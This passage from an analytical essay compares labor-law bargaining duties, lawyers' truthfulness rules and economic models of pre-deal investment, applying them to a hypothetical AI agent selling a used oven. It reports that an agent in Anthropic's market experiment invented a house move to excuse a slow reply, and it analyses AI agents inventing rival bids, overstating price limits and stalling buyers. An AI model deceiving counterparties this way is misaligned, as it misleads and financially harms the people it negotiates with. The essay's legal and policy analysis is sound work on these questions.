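New Zealand's duty is the broadest of the four. Section 4 of its Employment Relations Act 2000 forbids employers, employees and unions to mislead or deceive each other, directly or indirectly, and requires them to be responsive and communicative. It covers an employer's dealings with a single employee as well as with a union. In collective bargaining, another section requires each side to supply information on request if the other reasonably needs it to test a claim. This goes beyond *Truitt* because it isn't limited to claims of poverty. If a party has a good reason to keep the information confidential, an independent reviewer can examine it instead of the other side.

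### Does the duty produce agreements?

First contracts are the hardest test of the American duty, because the employer has often just opposed the union's election. Bloomberg Law's *What the 'First Contract' Metric Reveals—and Conceals* (2026) puts the average time to a ratified first contract at 463 days. Bloomberg Law's *Now It Takes 465 Days to Sign a Union's First Contract* (2022) gave nearly the same figure, based on 391 contracts signed since 2005.

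These averages pool many years, so they could hide a recent change. *How long does it take to bargain a union contract*, an article by the employer-side law firm Barnes & Thornburg, quotes an intermediate Bloomberg Law figure of 461 days for 553 contracts. If Bloomberg Law added 162 contracts to the earlier 391, the new ones took about 451 days on average, only slightly less than the earlier ones.

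The averages also leave out every union that never got a contract. A fact sheet from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, cites a study in which 43 percent of new unions still had no first contract after two years. In that study, employers' unfair labor practices were associated with significant delay, but this doesn't prove that the illegal conduct caused it. An employer determined to avoid a contract may both break the law and bargain slowly in legal ways. Complete figures don't exist because, as Bloomberg Law's *How Long Does It Take Unions to Reach First Contracts?* (2021) points out, private employers and unions don't have to report their contracts to the government.

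The figures show that employers and unions often go years without an agreement even when the law requires them to bargain in good faith. They don't show that the duty is useless, because they include no comparison group of unions whose employers were free to ignore them.

Weak remedies are probably part of the reason. An employer that believes a union election was flawed cannot appeal the Board's certification directly. It has to refuse to bargain, wait for the Board to find a violation and then challenge that finding in court. In *Ex-Cell-O* (1970), the Board decided that an employer that loses such a challenge does not have to compensate employees for raises they might have won in the meantime. The employer only has to start bargaining and post a notice.

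*Ex-Cell-O* is still the law. In February 2026, the NLRB voted two to one in *Longmont United Hospital* not to overrule it. The case concerned a hospital whose nurses finished voting in July 2021. The Board certified their union in April 2022, and the hospital refused to bargain. In June 2023, almost two years after the vote, a federal appeals court enforced the Board's order to bargain.

The majority argued that the threat of damages would deter employers from going to court, which is their only way to contest a certification. It also argued that paying employees for a contract nobody made would indirectly impose terms, which section 8(d) does not allow, and that the amount would be a guess. It added that the two sides would be arguing about past raises in a legal proceeding while bargaining over future ones, so employers would offer less and unions would demand more with the award in mind.

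Member David Prouty dissented. He argued that employers currently have no reason not to delay, even when they have no real case against the election. He would have let the Board estimate the loss using contracts at the employer's other plants, pay in the same area and industry, or raises the employer gave its nonunion staff.

The objection about guesswork has some force, because a new union has no detailed term sheet like the one in *SIGA*. But if a hospital refused to bargain with its nurses and gave all its other employees a 4 percent raise, estimating the nurses' loss would not take much guesswork. The majority's stronger argument is that Congress left employers no way to get a certification reviewed except by refusing to bargain.

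The Board can do more when the loss is easier to measure. An employer that cuts wages unilaterally may have to restore them and pay the difference. In *Thryv* (2022), the Board extended compensation to all direct or foreseeable financial harm, such as credit card interest. The law firm Taft's *A New NLRB Majority* lists *Thryv* among the precedents at risk now that Republicans control the Board.

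Even these remedies depend on a working agency. The Board needs three members to decide cases and, according to the National Law Review's *NLRB Has a Quorum* (2026), had been short of that number since President Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025. Two new members joined on January 7, 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Faces Hefty Case Backlog as New Members Formally Join Board* (2026) reported that hundreds of cases were waiting. New charges also have to wait. Faegre Drinker's *Sixth Circuit Rules Against NLRB's Cemex Decision and Other Key Labor Developments* (2026) explains that the agency assigns a charge only when an employee has time to investigate it.

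The Senate confirmed James Macy and gave Prouty another term in August, bringing the Board to four members (Harrison, 2026, *Republicans install anti-worker majority on NLRB*). *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) warns that the Board could stop functioning again, because the Supreme Court has ended the protection against removal for members of independent agencies. With four members, though, that would take two dismissals rather than one.

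Supporters of the Faster Labor Contracts Act, which the House passed in June 2026 by 230 votes to 193, have in effect concluded that a duty to negotiate isn't enough. The bill still needs the Senate's approval. Under the summary in Voteview's *119th Congress > House > Vote 576* (2026), talks on a first contract would have to begin within 10 days of the union's request. If the parties had no agreement after 90 days, they would go to mediation and then, if necessary, to arbitration. Arbitrators could then set contract terms, which *H.K. Porter* held that the Board could not do. NPR's *House approves labor-friendly bill with support from 20 Republicans* (2026) noted that Starbucks baristas in Buffalo who unionized in late 2021 still had no contract.

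### Why employers and not oven dealers?

One of several reasons Congress and the courts gave for singling out this relationship was the inequality between employer and employee. In the 1937 decision that upheld the act, reproduced in Open Casebook's *The Duty to Bargain*, Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes repeated the view that a single employee "was helpless in dealing with an employer". Employees depended on their daily wage and could not afford to leave if the pay was unfair.

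A consumer who faces an AI agent can be outmatched too, as people with the weaker agent were in Anthropic's market experiment. But a consumer can usually buy from someone else, and few employees can change jobs that easily. Labor law also relied on employees' rights to organize and strike, not on the duty to bargain, to make the parties equal. The closest equivalent for a consumer would be a capable agent of their own, which a duty to meet and give reasons does not provide.

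Congress also wanted industrial peace. Strikes interrupt commerce and hurt people outside the dispute, and discussion might prevent some strikes. This reason for a duty to bargain is weak in consumer sales. If the owner and the dealer fail to agree on the oven, there is no sale, and hardly anyone else is affected.

The third reason is recognition. Brennan explained in *Insurance Agents* that the employer's duty to bargain is essentially a corollary of its duty to recognize the union. An election would mean little if the employer could ignore the result. Consumers don't elect a representative whom the seller must accept, so this reason doesn't apply to them either. It would apply if the law gave consumers a right to have sellers deal with their chosen AI agents.

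Finally, an employer and its workforce will still be working together after the talks, and neither can easily replace the other. A consumer renegotiating with a landlord or an insurer may be in a similar position, but someone buying a used oven usually isn't. The case for borrowing labor law's duties is therefore strongest for renewals and other continuing relationships, and fairly weak for a single purchase in a competitive market.

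### Two moves under labor rules

Suppose these duties did apply to the oven sale. In **the unexplained offer (move 6)**, the agent names $9,200, refuses to explain it and will not discuss another price. Section 8(d) would allow the agent to insist on its price, but not to refuse to discuss it. If the owner offered $8,000, the agent would have to consider the offer with an open mind and respond. Australian law would also expressly require the agent to give reasons. After a real discussion, the agent could still hold out for $9,200, and the owner would keep the same $300 of the surplus as before.

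The agent's reasons might help the owner. If the agent said that similar ovens sell for $9,500, the owner could check. But a language model can produce a polite and plausible justification for any price almost effortlessly, so giving reasons is weak evidence of genuine consideration. The method of *H.K. Porter* would reveal more. If the dealer was offering the same model to other restaurants at $8,000, the agent's reasons for $9,200 would look like a pretext.

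*Truitt* matters for a variant of **the false limit (move 2)**. The agent writes, "The dealer can't afford to take less than $8,500. We'd be selling at a loss," instead of saying that it cannot go below $8,500. The owner asks for proof. Suppose the dealer bought the oven for $5,900 and spent $600 on transport and cleaning. Its invoices would show a cost of $6,500, so it would profit at any higher price. The dealer could produce the invoices and lose the argument, or withhold them and risk a finding of bad faith, so it would have done better not to make the claim.

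Under *Truitt*, the dealer can keep its costs private as long as its agent doesn't use them as an argument, which eases the worry in *Martel* about bottom lines.

The same feature makes the rule easy to evade. If the agent writes, "The dealer won't take less than $8,500," it has not claimed inability to pay, so under *Nielsen Lithographing* the owner could not demand the invoices. The statement is still false, because the dealer would take $6,800, but the ethics rules for American lawyers treat this kind of falsehood leniently.

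## How honest must lawyers be when they negotiate for clients?

A lawyer selling the oven for the dealer could tell the restaurant owner that the dealer won't take less than $8,500, knowing the dealer would take $6,800. In most of the United States this would not break the profession's rules, but inventing a rival bid of $9,000 could lead to discipline. The distinction matters for AI negotiators because lawyers have a similar job, working loyally for one side while still owing something to the other.

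The American Bar Association (ABA) drafts the Model Rules of Professional Conduct. The rules bind lawyers only in states that adopt them, and states often change the wording. According to the preamble, quoted in the Eastern District of New York's *Ethics for Mediation Advocates* (2018), a lawyer who negotiates should seek a good result for the client that is also "consistent with requirements of honest dealing with others". Rule 4.1 makes this requirement more specific.

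### Model Rule 4.1

Under the ABA's rule, a lawyer representing a client may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. A fact is material, roughly, if it could influence the other person's decision. Minnesota's version, *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* in the Minnesota Court Rules, is stricter because it leaves out "material". In Anthropic's market experiment, one agent excused a slow reply by inventing a house move. A lawyer who did the same would probably break Minnesota's rule but not the ABA's.

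The word "knowingly" narrows the rule further. According to the State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others*, a lawyer must actually know that the statement is false, whereas the law of misrepresentation can also cover careless statements. If the dealer made up a $9,000 bid and its lawyer believed the story, the lawyer could repeat it without breaking Rule 4.1. A lawyer who knew the bid was made up would still break the rule by attributing the claim to the dealer, because the official comment in Kansas Courts' *Transactions with Persons other than Clients* treats affirming another person's statement as misrepresentation if the lawyer knows it is false.

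Copying this wording for an AI negotiator would leave a gap, because a language model can mention a rival bid that appears nowhere in its instructions, and it may be impossible to prove that the model "knew" the bid was false. A safer rule would forbid the agent to mention a bid unless it has a record of that bid.

Under the same comment, lawyers generally have no duty to inform the other side of relevant facts. The Supreme Court of Minnesota considered an extreme example in *Spaulding v. Zimmerman* (1962), before the Model Rules existed. A doctor examined an injured car passenger for the defense and found an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery, that the passenger's own doctors had missed. The defense kept quiet and settled for $6,500. The court accepted that the defense lawyers may have had no duty to tell the passenger. It still let him reopen the settlement because he had been a minor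 and a judge had approved it without knowing about the aneurysm.

A lawyer may not always stay silent. Minnesota's comment treats some half-truths and omissions as equivalent to false statements. A lawyer for the dealer could usually keep quiet about the defective burner, but could not boast of a recent service without saying that the technician had found the fault. Rule 4.1 also requires a lawyer to disclose a material fact if silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless the rule on client confidentiality forbids disclosure.

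### What counts as a statement of fact

Comment 2 to Rule 4.1 gives lawyers room to bluff. It states that, under "generally accepted conventions in negotiation", people ordinarily don't take certain statements as statements of material fact, including estimates of the price or value of what is for sale and a party's intentions about what settlement it would accept. Legal Ethics Texas' *Ethics Question of the Month July 2020* (2020) quotes a Texas comment that excludes value estimates because people regard them as "opinion or conjecture". Georgia's comment explicitly permits "puffing". Comment 2 also states that lawyers must still avoid criminal and tortious misrepresentation.

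In 2006 the ABA's ethics committee explained Rule 4.1 in Formal Opinion 06-439, which is persuasive but not binding. The opinion concerns mediation in which a neutral person carries messages between parties in separate rooms. Some people had argued that a neutral's presence calls for extra candor, and others that parties who agree to mediate accept some deception. According to Ezel's *ABA Formal Opinion 06-439*, the committee rejected both arguments and applied the ordinary standard. It also concluded that the parties cannot agree to waive the rule's protection, so the rule is mandatory.

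The committee took its test from the *Restatement of the Law Governing Lawyers*. The test is whether the listener would reasonably take the lawyer's words as a statement of fact, or only as an expression of the speaker's state of mind. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must Lawyers Always Tell the Truth Even When Negotiating Settlement Agreements* (2024) discusses one of the committee's examples, in which a lawyer makes a false statement of material fact by misstating the cost of an employee benefit while knowing that it will cost only $20 per employee. A lawyer may not invent documents or eyewitnesses either. The law firm McGuireWoods notes that state bars have punished lawyers for lying about the limits of an insurance policy and for settling a case without revealing that their client had died.

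Lawyers who serve as mediators lack the leeway that negotiating lawyers have to make untrue statements, according to McGuireWoods's summary of a later ABA opinion, number 518. If an online marketplace used a single AI agent to settle a price between buyer and seller, its role would be closer to a mediator's, and there would be little reason to let it bluff either of them.

### The invented rival and the false limit

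Rule 4.1 almost certainly forbids **the invented rival (move 1)**. "Another restaurant has offered $9,000" is a statement of fact, and it is material because it would affect what the owner offers. The Arizona bar draws the line at a "specific, verifiable false claim", and its examples, a misstated cost and nonexistent evidence, are similar to an invented bid.

**The false limit (move 2)** ordinarily falls outside the rule if the agent keeps to the dealer's wishes. "The dealer won't take less than $8,500" describes what one party is willing to do. In the committee's view, the rule doesn't ordinarily cover statements about negotiating goals or willingness to compromise, even false ones.

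But a small change in wording can turn a bluff into a violation, and the committee warned lawyers not to phrase a negotiating position as a false statement of fact. "The dealer's partners met last night and rejected anything under $8,500" would be a lie about a meeting. "We'd be selling at a loss" would be a lie about costs, like the one about the employee benefit. Under *Truitt*, an employer that made such a claim might have to prove it, whereas a lawyer may not make it at all if they know it is false. "I cannot go below $8,500" is harder to classify, because the owner might hear it as either a firm preference or a report of the agent's instructions.

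### Should lawyers be free to bluff about their limits?

The usual defense of the convention is that it deceives nobody. Experienced negotiators assume that the first limit they hear is not final, and a statement nobody is expected to believe is arguably not a lie. A second defense is that clients need the leeway it gives their lawyers. Hope Todd, in a column for the D.C. Bar, writes that negotiation by its very nature often involves some deception, and that Rule 4.1 permits "a degree of guile".

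These two defenses don't fit together well. If the owner completely ignored the $8,500, the dealer would gain nothing by having its lawyer say it. The second defense is more plausible if the bluff is defensive. Where everyone exaggerates, a lawyer who names no limit may make the client seem desperate to sell, so each lawyer exaggerates to avoid standing out.

A third, practical argument seems to me stronger than either of these. A client's limit is hard to verify, because the client may never have named a figure, may change its mind overnight, and has probably discussed the matter only with its lawyer, in confidence. A ban on lying about limits would therefore mostly restrain lawyers who would have been honest anyway.

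Critics answer that the convention rewards skilled liars at the expense of people who don't know it. An experienced buyer who hears $8,500 might counter with $7,500, while an inexperienced one might believe the figure and pay it. The inexperienced buyer would keep $1,000 of the $2,700 surplus, $350 less than an even split would give. Another restaurant, for which the oven is worth only $8,000, might simply leave, and the dealer would lose a sale that could have made the two sides $1,200 better off in total.

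Bluffing also encourages more bluffing. *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation* (Cramton and Dees, 1993) attributes much undesirable deception to people who suspect others of cheating and feel justified in protecting themselves. In a survey described by the Kellogg School of Management, negotiators admitted deceiving others about 20 percent of the time but thought others deceived them more than twice as often. If people overestimate how often others lie, some of their defensive lying is a response to deception that isn't happening.

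A separate rule on dealing with people who have no lawyer gives inexperienced people some protection. Under the D.C. Bar's published version, a lawyer who should realize that such a person misunderstands the lawyer's role must make reasonable efforts to correct the mistake. A comment to the rule warns lawyers not to exploit the assumption that their advice is disinterested. The rule would be useful for a sales agent on the dealer's website, which the owner could easily mistake for a neutral assistant. But once the owner knew that the agent represented the dealer, the rule would not stop it from misstating the dealer's limit.

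### Does the convention carry over to AI negotiators?

The ABA committee tolerated false statements about a client's limit because of how listeners understand them. A California ethics committee took the same approach in 2015, when the state had no equivalent of Rule 4.1. The exception, as Ezel quotes it, covers statements on which negotiators "ordinarily would not be expected justifiably to rely". So if a restaurant owner could reasonably believe an AI agent's stated limit, the exception would not excuse a bluff about it.

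The owner might well believe the statement "I cannot go below $8,500," because it may sound like a fixed restriction, as when an online store's checkout rejects a discount code. Some developers also publish rules against misleading people. Other owners may assume that every sales bot exaggerates, and a dealer whose limit really was $8,500 would struggle to convince them. Agents also differ in how they were trained and instructed, and an owner who meets one for the first time has no reputation or body language to go by. There is probably no "generally accepted" convention yet for people who bargain with AI agents.

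A dealer could try to create one by announcing at the start that its agent may overstate its limits. An owner who read the warning would have less reason to rely on the $8,500. But the warning would do little to protect an owner who skipped it, and a dealer whose bluffs worked would have no incentive to make it prominent.

A simpler option is for the agent to decline to state the limit. The Kellogg School recommends this to human negotiators, who can say that for strategic reasons they aren't ready to discuss something. The dealer's agent could write, "I don't discuss the lowest price the dealer would take. The asking price is $8,500." It could then hold that price indefinitely.

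Declining to state the principal's limit can reveal information if the agent does it selectively. Suppose the agent states the limit when it really is $8,500 and declines otherwise. A regular customer would soon learn that a refusal means there is room to bargain. The agent therefore has to decline every time, even when the truth would help its principal. People find this consistency difficult, but a developer can build it into every copy of an agent.

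The $6,800 stays private with or without the bluff, which weakens the argument that clients need it. By not bluffing, the dealer gives up only the chance to persuade the owner that no lower price is possible, although that chance may be worth something if competing dealers' agents still bluff. The dealer's limit is also easier to prove, because the agent's instructions probably state it.

### Anthropic's reported talks with law firms

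In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how AI agents should negotiate. According to *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of the story, two people with knowledge of the company's thinking said it wanted to understand how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting a fair outcome. The new claims about Anthropic's plans come from unnamed sources, and the company declined to comment.

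Other details each come from a single person. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account, cites a person familiar with the work as saying that Anthropic was studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other. Another person, close to the company, said it had explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic was reportedly also considering how often an agent should check with its user, and how to make it wary of other agents without making it paranoid. The two accounts differ on which unnamed person described the concern about paranoia.

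Lawyers' rules are fairly clear about when a lawyer must check with the client. Under Model Rule 1.2, the client decides whether to accept a settlement, and the lawyer must consult the client about how to pursue the client's goals. The agents in Anthropic's own market closed deals without asking. A lawyer could do that only with authority given in advance, which a signed document could supply. Colliander compares the idea to a power of attorney.

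The document would help a counterpart most if the counterpart could read it. The owner could then confirm that the agent had authority to sell the oven and see whether its rules allowed bluffing. The dealer would have to keep the $6,800 out of the shared part. But if the dealer wrote all the rules, it could permit its agent to lie. A lawyer's client cannot authorize a breach of Rule 4.1. For the document to offer similar protection, the developer would need to set some rules that the dealer could not change.

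Lawyers are a less promising model for fair outcomes, because Rule 4.1 limits what a lawyer may say but not how the parties split the gains from a deal.

Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers have also publicly pointed to American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for a client, and to licensing exams for brokers and advisers. They suggested that AI agents might need similar certification and a test of whether an agent has understood its client. These measures would mainly protect the dealer from a bad agent and would do little for the restaurant owner on the other side.

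## Do duties during negotiation make bargains better or worse?

Economists who study negotiation mostly ask whether a duty raises or lowers the two sides' combined gain, regardless of which side gets more. A duty can raise that gain by encouraging useful spending before a deal, or lower it by discouraging research or keeping people from negotiating at all.

### Spending before there is a deal

Suppose the restaurant owner can pay a carpenter $600 to rebuild a counter around the oven before the two sides agree on a price. The new counter would make the oven worth $10,500 to the owner instead of $9,500, but would be useless without the oven. It would add $1,000 to the bargaining surplus, so the two sides together would gain $400 after the carpenter's fee.

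The owner will probably not do it. If the parties split the surplus equally, the dealer takes half of the extra $1,000 through a higher price. The owner then gets $500 for spending $600 and loses $100. The owner can't use the carpenter's bill to bargain for a lower price, because it has to be paid with or without a deal. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

If the law made the dealer repay the owner's costs whenever talks failed, the owner would want to spend $600 even on work that adds only $500. With the work done, the oven would be worth $10,000 to the owner, but the owner could get $600 back by walking away, so would pay at most $9,400. The dealer would owe $600 if the talks failed, so it would accept as little as $6,200. At the midpoint of $7,800, the owner gains $1,600 after paying the carpenter, which is $250 more than without the work. The dealer gains $350 less, so together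 they lose $100. This happens even though the dealer never repays anything, because the threat of repayment is enough to lower the price.

Both results follow from short formulas. Let *R* be what a party spends, *B* the amount this spending adds to the joint surplus, and *s* the party's share of that surplus.

- The spending benefits the two sides together if *B* > *R*.
- With no liability, the investor gains *sB* − *R*, and so invests only if *sB* > *R*.
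- With full repayment, the investor gains *sB*, and so invests whenever *B* > 0.

With an equal split, a rule of no liability therefore blocks every $600 project that would add between $600 and $1,200.

The owner could avoid the hold-up problem by agreeing on the price before calling the carpenter, so the problem is serious only when the work can't wait.

### Rules between the extremes

Bebchuk and Ben-Shahar (2001), in *Precontractual Reliance*, proved both results in general form and showed that the shortfall under no liability remains when both sides invest. They then looked for rules in between. Under one, each side bears a share of the total costs equal to its share of the surplus, so in the oven example the dealer repays half.

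| If the talks fail | Owner's result from spending $600 to add $1,000 | Owner's result from spending $600 to add $500 |
|---|---|---|
| The owner bears the whole cost | −$100 | −$350 |
| The dealer repays everything | +$500 | +$250 |
| The dealer repays half | +$200 | −$50 |
| *Result for both sides together* | *+$400* | *−$100* |

Only the rule of repaying half leads the owner to accept the good project and reject the bad one.

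A second rule would penalize a party for demanding a price that leaves the other with a loss, counting what the other has spent. In the $1,000 project, the dealer could then ask for no more than $9,900. A third rule would make the dealer repay the owner's costs, but only up to the amount that was worth spending. Richard Craswell had already examined a version of this cap in *Offer, Acceptance, and Efficient Reliance* (1996). According to Bebchuk and Ben-Shahar, he too found that a lack of liability can cause too little investment, but he considered only cases in which one side invests.

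All three rules are hard for a court to apply. To divide the costs, it has to know how the parties would have split the surplus. To police the price, it has to know what the oven was worth to the owner and what it cost the dealer to part with it. To apply the cap, it has to work out how much value each additional dollar would have created.

Bebchuk and Ben-Shahar therefore also proposed a rule that needs less information. If a party names its terms and then retreats from them, and the talks fail as a result, it must pay what the other side spent in the meantime. In **the gas line (move 5)**, suppose the agent offers the oven at $8,000, the owner spends $2,400 on the line, and the agent then demands $9,000. The dealer may insist on the new price, but if the owner leaves, the dealer owes the $2,400. If the agent had never named any terms, the dealer would owe nothing. A court would have to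 allow for changed circumstances and catch disguised retreats, such as keeping the price at $8,000 but adding an absurd delivery charge.

The model's assumptions are strong. Unlike the dealer and the owner, the parties know everything about each other, including each other's limits, and a court can verify what each of them spent. Bebchuk and Ben-Shahar also deliberately excluded lying and bad-faith bargaining, so their results concern who should pay for failed talks and don't directly support a general duty of good faith.

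### Would liability keep people from negotiating?

According to *Designing and Enforcing Preliminary Agreements*, American law rejected a general duty to negotiate in good faith because of worries that the duty would discourage negotiations, create uncertainty and put too much pressure on parties to reach a deal.

The first worry is justified for full repayment. A dealer that had to cover whatever its counterparts chose to spend might well refuse to talk to some of them. But having no liability can also prevent negotiations. Suppose another restaurant values the oven at $6,500 as is and $7,600 after $600 of carpentry. The dealer wants at least $6,800, so there is no deal without the carpentry. With it, the surplus is $800, or $200 after the carpenter's bill. If the two sides split the $800 equally, the restaurant's $400 doesn't cover the carpentry, so it never starts talking. If the dealer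 had to pay half the carpenter's bill when talks failed, each side could expect to gain $100. Bebchuk and Ben-Shahar conclude that some forms of liability would lead to more negotiations than no liability. However, they assume that talking itself costs nothing and that courts make no mistakes, so their model leaves out dealers that stay away because they expect courts to misjudge why talks failed.

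Competition may also solve the problem without liability. Grosskopf and Medina argue in *Regulating Contract Formation* that a party in a fairly competitive market also invests to get ahead of its rivals, and that this is often enough to produce the right amount of spending. Their argument applies better to a supplier bidding for a large customer than to the oven example, because rebuilding the counter does not make the owner a more attractive buyer to the dealer.

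### Liability after a preliminary agreement

Schwartz and Scott (2007) would start liability later, once the parties have a preliminary agreement. In their model, a project could take several forms, and nobody yet knows which would be profitable. The parties agree that each will invest at a certain time to find out. One may then be tempted to wait. If the project turns out to be hopeless, it has saved its money, and if the project looks good, it can bargain harder because the other party has already spent. Parties who expect this will make fewer such agreements. Schwartz and Scott would therefore let a party that invested on time recover its verifiable costs from one that strategically delayed.

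This conclusion assumes that an agreement assigns the investments and that a court can tell strategic delay from ordinary slowness. A typical sale of a used oven has no such agreement, and some business deals that appear to have one may not. Hwang (2019) argues that preliminary agreements signal a deal's momentum rather than serve as contracts. If so, a court that read a duty into every term sheet would surprise people who had only meant to record their progress.

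*Designing and Enforcing Preliminary Agreements* objects that protecting investment is only part of the reason for a duty to negotiate in good faith. If it were the only reason, the parties could promise to reimburse each other. The duty also discourages each side from using the time before signing to improve its bargaining position, and it can determine who bears certain risks, such as a change in interest rates in the *Tribune* loan. On this view, the settled terms should be "sticky rather than fixed", and damages for the lost bargain can be appropriate.

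Scholars also dispute how often courts protect spending when there is no agreement at all. The usual example is *Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores*, in which a baker recovered his losses after failed franchise talks. Scott, in *Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores and the Myth of Precontractual Reliance*, read the full trial transcript and found a misunderstanding. The chain had wanted Hoffman to put in $18,000 of his own money, while Hoffman was counting a loan from his father-in-law. The contribution the chain proposed from his own funds rose only from $18,600 to $22,100. Scott also surveyed the case law and found that courts overwhelmingly refuse to impose liability for statements in preliminary talks. Kostritsky, in *Uncertainty, Reliance, Preliminary Negotiations and the Hold Up Problem*, instead finds that courts do award costs when one party solicited the other's spending to reduce its own uncertainty.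 A dealer would then owe an owner the cost of installing a gas line if the dealer's agent had urged the work to find out whether the owner was serious.

### Research and disclosure

A duty to share information can cause the same hold-up problem. Suppose the owner pays an engineer $600 and learns that a simple adapter would make the oven worth $1,000 more. If the owner has to tell the dealer about the adapter before they settle the price, the dealer can bargain for half of the $1,000, and the owner loses $100. If the owner may keep quiet, the price stays the same and the owner gains $400. An owner who expected this duty would not hire the engineer.

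The legal scholar Anthony Kronman used this reasoning in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (1978) to distinguish information people search for from information they come across by chance. Forcing people to share the first kind discourages the search. If the owner had read about the adapter in a magazine while waiting for a haircut, a duty to share would cost the owner $500 but would not prevent any discovery. Procaccia (2025) offers some formal support for the argument about searching. In his model, a party has too little incentive to learn something if its counterpart observes what it learns, whatever damages the law provides for breach.

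*Mistake in Contract* builds on Kronman's distinction and would protect information that is both deliberately acquired and productive. Information is productive if it helps people create value, as knowing about the adapter does. Knowing that the restaurant must reopen on Friday only helps the dealer take a larger share, so there is little reason to reward an agent for finding it out.

In **the silent fault (move 3)**, the dealer knows that a burner needs a $1,100 repair. The dealer probably found the fault while cleaning or testing the oven for sale, so a duty to disclose it would do little to discourage research. Silence can also cause a sale that should not happen. A restaurant that would value a working oven at $7,500 might pay $7,200 for this one, but with the fault it is worth only $6,400 to the restaurant, $400 less than the dealer's limit.

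However, a duty to disclose only what the dealer *knows* gives it a reason to stop testing its ovens, because it could then truthfully say it didn't know. Requiring it to say whether it has tested the oven would reduce this problem, because buyers would pay less for an untested one.

If an AI agent can find the adapter for $1 instead of $600, the owner still gains $499 after sharing the discovery, so the duty no longer prevents the search. Kronman's case for secrecy is then much weaker. This is an inference from his argument, and it holds only when research is cheap. An agent can read every manual for the oven in a minute, but a person still has to light the burners to test them. And if both sides' agents can find a fact for $1, neither side needs a legal duty to disclose in order to learn it. Such a duty is most useful for facts that only one side can get, such as the dealer's service records.

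### Evidence on how people behave

There is little evidence on whether good-faith duties change bargaining. The most relevant experiment, reported in Stone and Stremitzer's *Promises, Reliance, and Psychological Lock-In* (2020), studied promises among 210 students at two University of California campuses. In two of the three groups, paired students could promise to send each other money before a random draw decided which of them could send it. The other student, the receiver, then chose an investment from 0 to 6, where 1 gave the best total result. Keeping the promise cost the sender $3. In one of these groups, senders could break their promises freely. In the other, they had to compensate the receiver in full if the receiver had invested anything.

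| Outcome | No enforcement | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Invested too little | 55.6% | 32.9% |
| Invested the best amount | 21.8% | 58.8% |
| Invested too much | 22.7% | 8.3% |
| Sender cooperated | 40.3% | 62.3% |

The overinvestment without enforcement is surprising because the hold-up model predicts underinvestment. Stone and Stremitzer suggest that receivers invested more to put moral pressure on senders, who would feel worse about letting them down. Senders were also asked what they would do if the receiver invested nothing, which left the promise unenforceable. In the group with enforcement, they chose to cooperate 18.9 percent of the time, compared with 40.7 percent in the group without it. Legal protection seems to have displaced some voluntary promise-keeping, although receivers could easily avoid the problem by investing.

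The students did not haggle over a price, and the rule resembled promissory estoppel more than a duty to bargain in good faith. The moral pressure also might not work on an AI negotiator, which may not respond to guilt as a person would.

Jung, Krebs and Leszczyńska (2025), in *Does It Matter What People Lie About?*, asked 832 German students and 885 people in Germany, Italy and the United States to judge lies in nine short business negotiation scenarios. Participants generally found lies about a party's limit acceptable, which matches the lawyers' convention on **the false limit (move 2)**. They condemned lies about the goods and thought the victim should be able to cancel the contract. Many considered it immoral for a seller to lie about alternative offers, as in **the invented rival (move 1)**, but did not think this should justify cancellation. These are opinions about other people's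 conduct, so they don't show that a legal duty would make anyone more honest.

Field evidence is no better. The figures on first union contracts have no comparison group. The appellate cases that Schwartz and Scott studied include only litigated disputes, so we can't tell from them how many talks a duty improved or prevented.

### When talks are nearly free

Economists built these models with human negotiators in mind. None of the studies above tests them on AI agents, so the points below are inferences.

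Requiring full repayment becomes unworkable when one agent can hold thousands of conversations. If the dealer's agent discussed the oven with 1,000 restaurants and each spent $600, the 999 that missed out could claim $599,400 over an oven worth less than $10,000. The rule against retreating from stated terms works better. Bebchuk and Ben-Shahar would not hold a seller liable merely for inviting many offers and fairly choosing one, but a dealer whose agent told 40 restaurants "the oven is yours" could be liable.

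**Stalling talks (move 4)** is also easier when negotiating takes little effort. A human salesperson who strings a buyer along wastes an afternoon too, but an agent can do it to hundreds of buyers with little effort. Scott relies on Jason Johnston's argument that negotiators already have a reason to say useful things, since delay hurts them. That reason weakens if one side loses almost nothing by waiting, even though the restaurant owner still loses valuable time. Reputation may not make up for this. *When Should an Offer Stick?* (Katz 1996) suggests that the law should defer to custom where people care more about their reputation than about the courts, but AI negotiators have few settled customs. The case for a duty therefore seems stronger when an agent faces a person than when two agents face each other.

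Complete records would ease the information problem that makes most of the intermediate rules impractical. The dealer's instructions may state its $6,800 limit, and the transcript shows every price the agent named. But a principal who expects a court to read the instructions could write in a false limit, and no log shows whether a new counter was worth building. Records are most useful for the rule about retreating from stated terms, since a court can compare two messages. They also show when an agent went silent. A three-day silence looks more suspicious from a machine that usually answers in seconds, although it may have been waiting for its principal.

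A stronger agent on one side could also reduce the other side's investment. If the owner expects 40 percent of the surplus instead of half, a $600 project must add more than $1,500 before the owner profits, up from $1,200. People in Anthropic's market experiment did not seem to notice when their agent was the weaker one. Owners who don't notice would keep investing as if they would get half, and would lose money on some projects.

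## Who is answerable when an AI agent negotiates in bad faith?

Nobody can sue the dealer's AI agent, because software has no legal personality and so cannot owe the restaurant owner a duty or pay damages. The owner has to sue a person or a firm, usually the dealer. The owner can fairly easily show that the agent's words count as the dealer's. Bad faith and fraud are harder to show, because they usually depend on what somebody knew or meant, and the dealer may never have read the conversation.

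Some scholars would make AI agents legal persons. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that this is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal personality, but they acted through human officeholders who could be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. If the dealer's agent became a legal person, the owner could sue it but could not collect damages, because it would have no money.

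### The agent's words count as the dealer's

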